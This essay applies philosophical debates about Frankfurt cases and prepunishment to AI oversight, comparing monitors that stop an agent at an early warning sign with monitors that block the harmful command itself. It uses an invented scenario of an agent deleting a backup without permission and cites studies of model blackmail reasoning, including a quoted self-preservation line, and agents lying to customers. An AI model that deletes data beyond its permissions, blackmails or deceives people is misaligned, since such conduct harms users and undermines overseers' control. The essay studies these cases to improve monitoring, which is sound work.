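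With an onset monitor that blocks the delete command, the agent can begin a deletion but cannot complete one as long as the monitor works. Vihvelin and Fischer can agree on that, but they disagree about which of the two silent monitors removes more options. For Vihvelin, it is the one that waits for the command, because the one that watches for signs removes nothing until it acts. For Fischer, it is the one that watches for signs, because it removes even the option of beginning a deletion.

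Real monitors can't predict every action as Black can. If two of the ten deletions came without any warning in the reasoning, the agent would delete the backup in 2 of the 70 runs that the monitor lets through. Deletion would then be an open option on any account of options, although a company might see dozens of clean runs before it saw a deletion. Replays can also end differently because of the monitor. Fischer describes a Black who tosses a coin to decide whether to let Jones vote as he was about to or force him to vote the other way. Replays of that story end differently even though nothing in Jones's mind differs. An engineer who sees varied endings should therefore check whether the agent or the monitor produced them.

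Now suppose the company had instead taken away the agent's permission to delete and left it no other route to the backup. None of the hundred continuations would end in deletion, with the monitor on or off. The record of a successful night might look the same as before, with a finished migration, an intact backup and no alarm, so it may not show whether the agent was unable to delete the backup or just didn't. If the agent can still delete the backup, but the company takes a long series of clean nights as proof that it can't and switches the monitor off to save money, about one run in ten will end with the backup gone.

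## When the monitor does intervene, what does an early trigger remove that a later one leaves?

Vihvelin's claim that Black takes nothing away applies only when he stays idle. She agrees that when he acts, the alternative is gone. In her coin bet, the chance of tails is zero on every evening when Black has fixed the toss. In the migration, an agent can no longer delete the backup if its run ends at t1, when its reasoning turns to deleting it, or if a monitor blocks its command at t2. Since both triggers remove that option, any extra loss from acting early must come from what the agent could still have done between t1 and t2.

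### What the agent keeps until t2

Under an onset monitor, the agent can use the time between the sign and the command to finish the migration in small batches, ask the operator about the disk space, or take a first step towards deletion. A monitor that ends the run at the sign removes all three options.

If an onset monitor ends the run at the first command, the agent has no time to change its mind afterwards. If the monitor holds the command for approval, the agent may withdraw it before anyone answers. With any onset monitor, the agent can still consider the deletion and reject it before issuing a command.

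A visible signal may also come later than it seems. In a version of Frankfurt's story that David Blumenfeld published in 1971, natural forces take over if the person flushes deep red. Vihvelin classes this as onset intervention because the decision itself causes the flush, even though the flush looks like an early sign. If a line in an agent's reasoning likewise results from a choice the agent has already made, a stop at t1 comes too late to prevent the choice from beginning, but it still removes the time in which the agent could have reconsidered.

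### How much is a first move worth?

Vihvelin equates the ability to make the first move with freedom of will, which she considers the traditional basis of moral responsibility. She borrows Kant's image of a will that "sparkles like a jewel" even when it cannot achieve its purpose. She admits that this freedom is fragile under an onset intervener, because it lasts only until the person makes a wrong move. But she argues that everyone's freedom of will is fragile, since a bullet, a fast car or a stroke can end it.

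Fischer argues that an intervener who acts on a prior sign leaves the agent only a "flicker of freedom." Some of Frankfurt's critics, including Peter van Inwagen, had argued that Black can't remove every alternative, because it is still up to Jones whether he acts on his own or under Black's control. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) replies with an example in which Jones raises his left eyebrow before choosing to vote for the Democrat and his right before choosing the Republican. Black wants a vote for the Democrat and will take over if he sees the right eyebrow go up. Jones raises the left. He could have raised the right, but he doesn't control his eyebrows voluntarily, and Fischer thinks this alternative is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible for his vote.

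An alternative is "robust" if it could explain the person's responsibility. Fischer doesn't fully define the term, but he requires at least that the alternative involve voluntary behaviour. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, quoted in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* (Hunt and Shabo, 2013), requires more. The person must have been able to will something else, and must have understood that willing it would spare her the responsibility she actually has. Jones's eyebrow meets neither Fischer's requirement nor Pereboom's.

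Fischer and Vihvelin can both say that a later trigger leaves something more substantial than an early one does, though they disagree about whether responsibility requires it. Fischer's flicker is the involuntary sign, while Vihvelin's first move is the start of a choice. In setting out the case against Frankfurt, Fischer writes that being able to begin to choose otherwise would appear robust enough for those who tie responsibility to alternatives, even if somebody blocked the choice at once.

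These tests are designed for assigning blame, but an overseer cares about the interval between t1 and t2 for a different reason. The company gains nothing from letting an agent start a deletion that the monitor will always block. Whether the agent gains anything depends on whether it has a will in the sense that matters to Vihvelin, which is an open question. The interval is valuable to the company because the agent may use it to finish the work or ask for help. How much the company loses by stopping the agent at t1 therefore depends on how often an agent that has shown the sign would go on to behave well.

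### If the sign settles the choice

The best-known reply to Frankfurt, the dilemma defence, begins with the sign. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed it. As Hunt and Shabo set it out, Black needs some sign to tell him that he can leave Jones alone. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Either the sign, or whatever lies behind it, causally determines Jones's decision, or it does not.
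2. If it does, incompatibilists will deny that Jones is responsible, because they hold that nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier causes determined. Frankfurt cannot simply assume that they are wrong.
3. If it does not, Jones may show the sign and still decide the other way. Black has seen the sign and stood down, so nothing prevents this, and Jones has an alternative.

In neither case has Frankfurt described someone who is clearly responsible and clearly has no alternative.

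This argument is about the sign that keeps Black idle, but we can ask the same question about a sign that makes a monitor act. If the agent's reasoning at t1 settles that it will delete the backup, stopping it at t1 removes no choice that was still open. Otherwise, the agent would have left the backup alone in some of the stopped runs.

In the looser sense of "option", though, an agent that is certain to delete the backup may still have the option of asking the operator first, if it has a working line to them and enough time to use it. An early stop removes that option but doesn't prevent any good result that would otherwise have occurred.

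Fischer has argued that determinism and Black's presence together leave Jones unable to choose otherwise, and that this is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility. Cohen replies in *Fischer’s Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument* that one fact can entail another without explaining it. Every fact about the Beatles entails that 2 + 2 = 4, but none of them explains it. If determinism alone rules out alternatives, then determinism and Black's presence together entail that Jones has none, but so do determinism and a lecture across town. Similarly, if the reasoning at t1 makes it certain that the agent will not ask the operator, then adding the stop contributes nothing to that guarantee.

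Cohen reports a point by Stewart Goetz, which Fischer now accepts, that no earlier sign of Jones's choice can be infallible unless causes beyond his control determine that choice. Fischer (1995), in *Libertarianism and Avoid Ability*, had considered another possibility, which goes back to the theologian Luis de Molina: there might be facts about what a person would do even though nothing determines her to do it. Molina thought that God knows such facts, but a software monitor cannot access them.

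Software makes a perfect sign of what an agent will do possible in principle. If an engineer saves the agent's complete state, including the random seed, and freezes everything the agent will interact with, she can run a copy ahead and see what it does. But the sign would then be that entire state, much like Vihvelin's extreme case of a predictor who works from the state of the whole universe. The saved state also doesn't include the operator's reply, which might change what the agent does. A monitor that reads a few lines of reasoning has far less information, so overseers should expect to stop some runs that would have gone well.

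The number of such runs is easy to write down. If n runs show the sign and a share p of them would go on to deviate, stopping all of them at the sign includes

n × (1 − p)

runs that would not have deviated. In the invented replays of the migration, n is 30 and p is one third, which gives 20. An onset monitor stops none of those 20, because the agent never issues the command. The two triggers stop the same runs only if p is 1.

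### Choices with a buffer

Frankfurt's defenders have tried to escape the dilemma by changing the trigger. Eleonore Stump suggested that a decision has parts, so Black can react to the first part of an unwanted decision. Widerker replied that Jones could then still begin the unwanted decision, and that decisions have no parts. Defenders of "buffered" cases grant both points for the sake of argument and put the trigger at an earlier step, which Jones must take before he can make the unwanted decision.

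The philosopher David Hunt's example is called Revenge. In the version given by Hunt, in *Black the Libertarian*, it goes like this:

1. Smith plays a humiliating practical joke on Jones, and the thought of killing Smith comes to Jones unbidden.
2. Jones could decide against it, but given his psychology, he would first have to consider not killing Smith.
3. Black has a device that will force Jones to decide on murder if he so much as considers the alternative.
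4. Jones goes for a walk, nurses his grievance, never considers sparing Smith, and kills him. The device does nothing.

Jones must consider the alternative to decide against the murder, but considering it does not guarantee that he will. The device therefore only has to intervene if he considers it, and needs no sign that predicts what he will decide. Nothing determines Jones's choice and he acts on his own, so he seems responsible, although he could not have decided otherwise.

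Pereboom independently devised a similar case, Tax Evasion. In a later version, Joe decides to cheat on his taxes and could have decided otherwise only after giving his moral reasons a certain amount of attention. He doesn't give them that much attention, and if he had, a device would have taken over. Pereboom says the agent in such a case is intuitively responsible, is clearly not determined to decide as he does, and has no robust alternative.

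One objection is that Jones could and should have at least considered sparing Smith. Hunt agrees that Jones may be to blame for not considering it, but denies that this explains his blame for the decision to kill, because merely considering the alternative would not have made him less blameworthy. Hunt contrasts Jones with Jack, a smoker who can quit only by joining a support programme. If Jack joins, a friend will slip him a pill that makes the craving irresistible. Joining might still count in Jack's favour if he did it in order to quit, but not if he did it to meet an attractive woman. Jones cannot start considering sparing Smith as a means of sparing him, because he would already need to have the idea in mind.

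Another objection, from David Palmer, is that Joe could have avoided deciding at the exact moment he did, by starting to attend to his moral reasons instead, and that Joe is responsible only for deciding at that moment. Hunt and Shabo answer with the case of Zeke, who corners a witness and looks him in the eye for one second before deciding to shoot. If Zeke had waited two seconds, he would have been equally to blame for the same thing. Their answer supports counting "delete the backup now" and "delete it in ten seconds" as one option for most purposes.

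Philosophers still dispute these cases. *Blameworthiness and Buffered Alternatives* (2016) argues that the agent had a relevant alternative at the time, and *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives* (Paskell, 2025) raises a new dilemma for the cases. According to *Neo-Frankfurtians and buffer cases*, some defenders now claim only that alternatives don't explain responsibility, not that people can be responsible without them.

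### A buffer in front of the deletion

Unlike Hunt's device, which guards the route to the good decision, an overseer wants to guard the route to the bad one. If the migrating agent can delete the backup only after considering it, a monitor that ends every run at that thought will prevent every deletion without having to predict whether the agent would go through with it. This is an advantage over watching for a sign that only tends to come before deletions.

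An agent can think of deletion without going on to delete anything, so the monitor also ends runs in which the agent would have considered deletion and rejected it. The corresponding problem doesn't arise in Revenge, because Jones never enters the buffer. A single counterexample would refute the principle of alternative possibilities, so Hunt needs only one case in which the device stays idle and Jones is responsible, whereas an overseer has to deal with every run that does enter the buffer.

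Hunt's defence of Revenge even gives an overseer a reason not to end a run at this point. He argues that merely considering an option does not even begin to commit anyone to it. If he is right, an agent that has only considered deleting the backup has not started to delete it. Buffered cases show how a monitor could catch every deviation without foresight, but they give no reason to think that the runs the monitor ends would have gone badly.

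Hunt can stipulate that Jones must consider an alternative before he chooses it, but an agent may issue a delete command without first writing anything about the deletion. An engineer can instead create the necessary step by making the command work only after the agent has sent a separate request. A monitor can then respond to the request before the command deletes anything, without relying on the agent's reasoning.

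Hunt considers a case in which a device like Black's guards Jones's choices throughout his life. Jones would never consider an alternative to anything he did, and Hunt concedes that such a person seems too weird to count with any confidence as a moral agent. Similarly, if a monitor ends a run at any mention of deletion, the surviving runs are those in which the agent never raises the possibility. An agent short of disk space ought to check what is using it, and the backup may be the largest item. A monitor that ends every run in which the agent asks whether the backup could be deleted also ends the runs in which the agent would have sensibly answered no.

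In defending his extended case, Hunt suggests two ways to place the trigger further along. One is to distinguish recognising that one might do something from asking whether to do it. The other, which he takes from Pereboom, is to wait for another necessary step, such as giving a moral reason enough weight. Both ideas work for the migration. Suppose that in 100 replays every deletion passes through the same steps, with these invented numbers:

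| Trigger | Runs that reach it | Runs that would have deleted the backup | Runs stopped unnecessarily |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mentions deleting the backup | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| asks whether to delete it | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| writes a plan to delete it | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| issues the delete command | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All but the last are early signs, but stopping at the mention ends ten times as many harmless runs as stopping at the plan. Moving the trigger one step later can therefore let many harmless runs continue and still catch every deletion before it begins, but it leaves the overseer less time to act.

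### Closing one branch or ending the run

Black wants Jones to do something, so he cannot simply kill him. In the voting story, he would stop Jones from voting for the Republican and make him vote for the Democrat. Jones would still be acting, though not freely, and would go on to make other choices the next day. If an overseer ends the migration, the agent can no longer carry out the deletion or continue in any of the permitted ways. For that run, the overseer's intervention is more like the bullet or the stroke in Vihvelin's remark about fragile freedom than like Black's intervention.

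Correction is closer to what Black does, because the agent carries on. It can also leave more options open than Black does, since an overseer can rule out the deletion without choosing what the agent does instead. But an instruction alone may not remove any options, as the deletion during Replit's code freeze showed. To remove the option to delete, the overseer must also block the action.

In the comparison below, "correct" means that the overseer removes the delete command from the agent's tools, tells it to keep the backup and lets it continue. At t2, she also blocks the command the agent has already issued, assuming she can intercept it in time. The agent's options at t1 are to finish, ask, delete, or begin and then cancel. Without an intervention, all 30 runs that show the sign would end in deletion if the sign is decisive. If it is not, 10 would, and in the other 20 the agent would finish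 or ask without starting to delete anything.

| Intervention | Options removed if the sign is decisive | Options removed if the sign is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| End the run at the sign (t1) | All four options in 30 runs, although the agent would have used only "delete" | All four options in 30 runs, including 20 in which the agent would have finished or asked |
| Correct at the sign (t1) | "Delete" and "begin and cancel" in 30 runs; the agent can still finish or ask | The same two options in 30 runs, including 20 in which the agent would not have used them |
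| End the run at the first command (t2) | In 30 runs: finishing, asking, completing the deletion and cancelling it | The same options in 10 runs; nothing in the other 20 |
| Correct at the first command (t2) | In 30 runs: completing the deletion and cancelling it unprompted; the agent can still finish or ask | The same options in 10 runs; nothing in the other 20 |

If the sign is decisive, both triggers affect the same runs, and acting at t1 rather than t2 removes only the first move and some time the agent would not have used well. If it is not, acting at t1 also affects 20 runs that needed no intervention. This is the main drawback of an early trigger, and it is much worse if the overseer ends the runs than if she corrects them.

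Waiting for the first command helps by reducing the number of runs the overseer shuts down, but it does not make shutdown any milder for those runs. An agent whose delete command has just failed could still move the data in small batches or write to the operator, and shutdown removes both options.

The form of the intervention can therefore matter more than its timing. With the non-decisive sign, correcting the agent at t1 leaves it able to finish or ask in all 30 runs, while ending the run at t2 leaves it able to do so in only 20. The early correction removes more options in total, 60 (two in each of 30 runs) compared with 40 for the late shutdown (four in each of 10). But it removes only the two ways of starting a deletion, so the menu's value to the company stays at 8. Shutdown reduces that value to 0 if an unfinished migration is worth nothing.

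This advantage depends on how narrow the correction is. If the agent also needs the delete command to clear temporary files, removing the command takes away a permitted way to free disk space, perhaps the best one. Blocking only the deletion of the backup would stop the deviation and still let the agent clear those files.

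## How well do early signs predict that a system will deviate?

In the invented replays of the migration, one in three agents that mentioned deleting the backup went on to delete it. The number of false stops depends on that fraction. The dilemma defence concerns whether an early sign settles the later choice. With software, researchers can measure how often that choice follows the sign.

### Predicting a refusal from unfinished reasoning

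Chan and colleagues tested how well a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. They used five openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Further training on long worked solutions had improved these models' reasoning but left them more willing to answer harmful requests. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model receives a harmful request from one of three public test sets, writes out its reasoning and answers.
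2. The researchers cut the reasoning back from the end, one sentence at a time. At each cut they make the model answer at once, as if it had reasoned no further.
3. An automated judge labels each answer safe (a refusal) or unsafe.
4. A monitor tries to predict the label from the reasoning.

The monitors that read the text included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, several trained text classifiers and seven computer science students. A linear probe instead estimated the chance of a safe answer from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes.

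Chan and colleagues scored the monitors mainly by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The positive class here is "safe", so precision is the share of a monitor's "safe" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of safe answers that it identified. A monitor with a high F1 predicts refusals well, but it may not catch a high share of harmful answers.

When given all of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the probe scored 69 out of 100 on one test set. A small version of GPT-4.1 and a classifier built to detect harmful text both scored about 52, and random guessing that matched the proportion of safe answers scored 27. The students also did worse than the probe in a smaller trial with 60 examples. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on surface features such as the length of the reasoning.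 Chan and colleagues attribute the text monitors' poor scores to mismatches between reasoning and answer: safe-looking reasoning sometimes led to harmful answers, and harmful-looking reasoning sometimes led to safe ones.

To see what such a score means for an overseer, suppose that 27 of 100 answers are safe and that the probe's precision and recall for safe answers are both 70%. It labels 27 answers safe, 19 of them correctly, and 73 unsafe, 65 of them correctly. If the overseer stops all 73, about one in nine of those stops is a mistake (8 of 73). That is a good result, but because 73 of the 100 answers are harmful, an overseer who stopped every answer would be right almost three times in four.

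The probe's F1 rose roughly in a straight line as it was given more of the reasoning, from about 50 with none to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judge that reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. Probes trained to forecast an answer 50 sentences ahead had an F1 of only 35 to 40 when given the first five sentences or fewer. If 27% of answers are safe, a monitor that always predicts "safe" has 27% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 43. The weakest early forecasts may therefore have been no better than always predicting "safe".

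Probes trained on complete reasoning forecast better from partial reasoning than probes trained specifically to forecast. Chan and colleagues suggest that the early reasoning may largely settle whether the model refuses, while later sentences mostly elaborate. If so, stopping a model halfway would remove few outcomes that were still possible. The steady rise in F1 as the probes get more of the reasoning suggests otherwise, since a probe that could detect a settled outcome early would gain little from the rest. But a weak forecast doesn't prove that the outcome is still open, because the probe may be unable to detect an outcome that is already settled.

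The tests behind these results also differ from the migration. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, had no tools, and lacked the extra safety training that commercial developers usually add. Every request was harmful, so the tests covered only whether the model would refuse. The agent in the migration has a legitimate task and might depart from it in many ways.

### Restarting from the same state

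Replaying a run from a saved state, as in the migration example, tests openness more directly. If k of n continuations deviate, k/n estimates the chance of deviation from that state, with a standard error of

√[(k/n)(1 − k/n) / n].

If the system deletes the backup in 33 of 100 continuations from t1, the estimated probability of deletion is 33%, give or take about 5 points. The closer the estimate is to 0% or 100%, the more settled the outcome is at t1.

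This can separate two situations that look the same in the migration figures. In one, every agent that mentions deletion has a one-in-three chance of deleting the backup. In the other, a third of those agents are already certain to delete it and the rest are certain not to. Stopping 30 runs makes about 20 false stops in both situations, but the outcomes were still open only in the first.

We can't tell which is the case from Chan and colleagues' data, because they generated only one answer at each cut and forced the model to give it immediately. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, explains that if a model needs a later sentence to reach its usual answer, it won't give that answer when forced to respond earlier, and the earlier sentences will all look unimportant. The study therefore lets the reasoning continue before comparing the answers.

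In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to misconduct. In their test scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. They took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan had a comparatively large effect on the outcome, while sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost none.

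An overseer might well find the sentence about survival the more alarming of the two. It could be a useful sign even if it doesn't cause the blackmail, just as the twitch in Frankfurt's story predicts Jones's decision without causing it. But Macar and colleagues started from chains that ended in blackmail, so we can't tell from their results how often the same sentence appears in chains that end without blackmail.

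For agents that use tools, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success from successive points in a run:

V(hₜ) = P(success, given the history up to step t and the remaining budget of steps).

An overseer would want the same quantity for deviation instead of success. The agents in this study were fixing real software bugs, and Shen and colleagues examined 47 failed runs by their main agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. In one run, the agent ran a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Of 32 restarts from before the search, 9 succeeded, and of 32 from after it, none did.

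The step with the largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. This supports the idea that outcomes are often settled early, although in 30 of the runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. However, *Ulterior Motives* (2026) found that when models reason in strings of numbers instead of words, their early reasoning sometimes looks misaligned and later steps correct course towards an acceptable answer. A monitor that acted on the early steps would have stopped those models unnecessarily.

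Shen and colleagues also asked four AI judges to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. About two thirds of the steps they marked did not lower the agent's chance of success. The two newest judges marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs by the main agent and in all 10 successful runs by a weaker agent. A monitor that ended every run at the first apparent mistake would evidently end most of the successful ones.

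Restarting requires engineers to restore the environment exactly, which Shen and colleagues managed for about three quarters of the runs they tried. It can also miss rare deviations. If one continuation in 100 deviates, a set of 100 restarts will contain no deviation about 37% of the time.

### Forecasting trouble in agent runs

Most forecasting studies of agents predict whether the agent will fail at its task. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Published scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.94. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes can predict failure from the first round of an agent's interaction with its environment.

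High scores of this kind can be misleading, because a predictor can get one from differences in task difficulty alone, even if it can't predict which attempts at a task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two software tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same number.

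An overseer already knows the task and needs to know whether this particular run will deviate. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Probes on activations averaged about 0.51, which casts doubt on the result from Ruan and colleagues, although the two groups used different models and tasks. Chan and colleagues' scores may have the same weakness, because the scores pool many requests and the probe may partly have learned which requests a model tends to refuse.

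The signal became stronger later in the run, with AUROC rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten in one large set of runs (0.5 is chance level). The signal was also weaker for more capable models. Among 17 models, AUROC was 0.83 for the least capable and below 0.5 for the two most capable. If misconduct follows the same pattern as failure, early signs may become less useful as agents improve.

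Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping runs early would increase the number of tasks solved with a fixed amount of computing only if within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold is based on computing use. An overseer trying to prevent the loss of a database could reasonably accept a much less accurate monitor.

A monitor can also wait for a confident prediction before ending a run. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a predictor that ended a run only when it estimated the chance of success at above 90% or below 10%. The predictor ended 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on another, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those runs on the first and 90% on the second.

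Some runs that fail could have succeeded without help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the state of simulated robots at regular intervals and restarted them from each saved point. In one test, 14 of 66 failed runs had passed through a state from which the robot, if left to continue, would have succeeded at least half the time by a cautious estimate. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised the number to 34. Ending a run at one of those points would have removed a real chance of success, even though the run later failed.

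Failing at a task is different from deviating, because an agent can fail while respecting every permission, or complete a migration by deleting the backup without permission. There appears to be no published count of how often agents flagged for misconduct would have gone on to behave well without help. *The Agent Knew* (2026), which tested four 2025 models in simulated customer service, comes closer to studying misconduct. Agents sometimes told the customer something false that made a forbidden change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The paper found such statements before 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules and before none of the 667 permitted changes.

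A monitor that stopped the agent at the false statement would have made no false stops in that sample, but it would have missed about three quarters of the violations. Lying to a customer is presumably itself outside the agent's instructions, so the lie is both the onset of one deviation and an early sign of another.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) looks at runs in which an agent is about to refuse a harmful request. Flagging such a run prevents no harm and takes up time that reviewers could have spent on a real attack. In one of the paper's configurations, a monitor flagged 47% of these runs before the evidence of harm had appeared.

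### Why rare deviations make for many false stops

Even a fairly accurate sign can be wrong about most of the runs it flags if few runs deviate. Write D for "this run would deviate" and S for "this run shows the sign". Bayes' rule gives the chance of deviation given the sign:

P(D | S) = P(S | D) P(D) / [P(S | D) P(D) + P(S | not D) P(not D)].

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 runs would deviate, and an early sign appears in 90% of those runs and in 5% of the others.

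- Runs flagged correctly: 0.90 × 100 = 90.
- Runs flagged wrongly: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495.
- Chance that a flagged run would deviate: 90 / 585, or about 15%.

An overseer who ends every flagged run ends 585 runs, 495 of which would not have deviated. Most of the stops are false because harmless runs outnumber deviating ones by 99 to 1. The sign is still informative, since a flagged run has a 15% chance of deviating, compared with 1% for all runs.

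In the replays of the migration, the onset monitor made no errors because it recognised the delete command perfectly. A real one may flag the deletion of a temporary file as the deletion of a backup. Suppose an onset monitor catches 95% of deviations and wrongly stops 0.5% of other runs. It then correctly stops 95 runs and wrongly stops about 50, so about 66% of its roughly 145 stops are right. The next table keeps both monitors' error rates the same and changes only how common deviation is.

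| Runs in 10,000 that would deviate | Stops at the early sign | of which false | Stops at onset | of which false |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 450 | 995 | 45 |
| 100 | 585 | 495 | about 145 | about 50 |
| 1 | about 501 | about 500 | about 51 | about 50 |

Two thirds of the stops at the early sign are justified when one run in ten deviates, but almost none are when one in 10,000 does. At that lower rate, even the onset monitor's stops are nearly all unjustified. In the middle row, the onset monitor catches more deviations than the early sign does, with about a tenth of the false stops, so the only reason to act on the sign is to gain time. For at least half of the stops at the early sign to be justified in that row, the sign could appear in no more than about 0.9% of harmless runs.

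The same arithmetic applies to Chan and colleagues' probe. In the worked example with 100 answers, it caught 65 of the 73 harmful answers (89%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 27 safe ones (30%). At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs deviated, it would flag 89 runs correctly and about 2,900 wrongly. The probe would probably flag ordinary work less often than reasoning about harmful requests, so the real number of wrong flags might be much lower. Still, a good score on a test where most answers are harmful is weak evidence of how many false stops there would be when most runs are harmless.

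Figures from companies suggest that serious deviations are rare in ordinary use, although monitors may miss some. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand relays OpenAI's account of a monitor that covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one run in 10,000, set off moderate alerts. Many of these conversations were deliberate tests by staff. None in real use set off the most severe alert.

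Snowflake, a data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal use. Reviewers found that 561 of them (92%) were authorised work that can resemble an attack, such as permission checks and defensive security reviews. They confirmed 21 detections, classed 2 as candidates and set aside 26 that needed more context. The company built the detector mainly to catch people misusing agents, not agents exceeding their instructions, and says the figures do not measure the detector's accuracy in production.

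### The errors that early stopping hides

Snowflake's reviewers could sort the sessions because the agents had already acted. An overseer who ends a run at an early sign has no later conduct to check. In the illustrative example, the overseer's records would list 585 stopped runs and no deviations, whether all of those runs had been about to deviate or none had.

Ten runs in the example deviate without showing the sign, and somebody will probably find the damage. An overseer who learns from experience will therefore hear about these missed deviations but not about false stops, and will have reason to make the monitor more sensitive. That will cause more false stops, which will also go unnoticed. An onset monitor leaves better evidence, because a reviewer can tell whether a stop was justified by comparing the blocked command with the agent's permissions.

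Published tests do little to fill this gap. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how developers test the monitors that review agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned system might do. These tests measure how many attacks a monitor catches, but they can't show how many ordinary runs would have ended well if nobody had stopped them. GovAI concludes that what the two companies publish is not enough for outsiders to judge how effective the monitors are overall.

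To measure how often flagged runs would deviate, an overseer has to let some of them continue where they can do no damage. She might pick one in ten at random and continue it in an isolated copy of the company's systems. In the example that is about 59 runs. If 9 of them deviate, the estimated chance of deviation is 15%, with a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to show that most of the stopped runs would not have deviated. The estimate is reliable only if runs behave in the copy as they would in the real systems.

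Another approach is to give the same tasks to an agent with and without the monitor. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this with a critic, a small model that predicted failure during the run. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent. They counted recoveries, where an agent failed alone but succeeded with the critic, and disruptions, where the reverse happened. If p is the failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that recover and d the share of successes that the critic disrupts, then

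change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The critic raises the success rate only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the predicted gain in the success rate was about 4.5 percentage points. With a different agent and a set of factual questions, the success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the critic intervened. The critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 across the agents tested, so its high accuracy did not indicate that intervening would help.

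If the intervention ends the run, no failed task can recover, so r is zero and the success rate can only fall or stay the same. Only the harm it prevents can therefore justify stopping a run early, and an overseer has to measure that harm separately from the lost work. She also has to repeat the measurement after each change to the model, since training against a sign can make it less informative.

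## Should a system be left the chance to correct itself?

In the invented replays of the migration, 20 of the 30 agents that mentioned deleting the backup left it alone. An overseer who stops every run when the agent mentions deletion loses the work those 20 would have finished. Stopping them that early might also be wrong. Philosophers who write about punishment have argued that a person about to commit a crime should have the chance to reconsider, and the same might seem true of software.

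### A fine for tomorrow's speeding

The philosopher Christopher New opened the debate in 1992 with a story about a traffic fine, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells. Ben, a policeman, knows that Algy will break the speed limit at 10.31 tomorrow morning. Algy radios Ben and offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket today, but says he will flee the country without paying if Ben waits until after the offence. Ben writes a ticket with tomorrow's date, Algy's wife hands over a cheque, and Ben cashes it. The next morning Algy speeds, exactly as the ticket describes.

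New doesn't think the ticket is wrong merely because it came before the offence. The natural objection is that Algy was innocent when he paid. *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (Lake, 2010) sets out New's answer, which separates two meanings of "Don't punish the innocent". It may rule out punishing a person for an offence he never commits, or for one he has not committed yet. Ben doesn't break the first rule, which is hard to dispute, because Algy does speed. The second rule would forbid the ticket, but New thinks it much less obvious, and obeying it would let Algy go unpunished. We don't normally punish in advance because we can't be sure what people will do. New suggests that this uncertainty may be the only obstacle, and that morality itself may not forbid the practice.

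Williams, in *Beyond Minority Report*, thinks New dismisses innocence too quickly. If a person is innocent of a crime only when he never commits it, then a baby is already as guilty as the adult it will become, and nobody can ever go from being innocent to being guilty. This is a strong objection, and better predictions would not weaken it.

In his 1994 reply to New, Saul Smilansky argues, along Kantian lines, that we must treat a future offender as someone able not to offend. This argument does not depend on what "innocent" means. Algy may still decide at the last moment to drive within the limit, which Smilansky calls "last-minute moral improvement". By issuing the ticket today, Ben treats that decision as already made, and so treats Algy as an object to manage.

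### If the prediction cannot fail

Smilansky's argument is clearly strong when predictions are good but can be wrong. Williams discusses a police department, like the one in the film *Minority Report*, whose crime predictions are right 99% of the time. If the department punished 100 people in advance, about one of them would have decided against the crime. If the predictions cannot fail, there is no such person, and it is less clear what the argument protects.

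Leaving a system the chance to correct itself might protect an ability, since Algy can still turn back even if he certainly won't. Williams points out that even if the department knows a man called Charles will hit a stranger tomorrow, its knowledge doesn't force him to do it. Vihvelin made the same point about the coin that Black leaves untouched.

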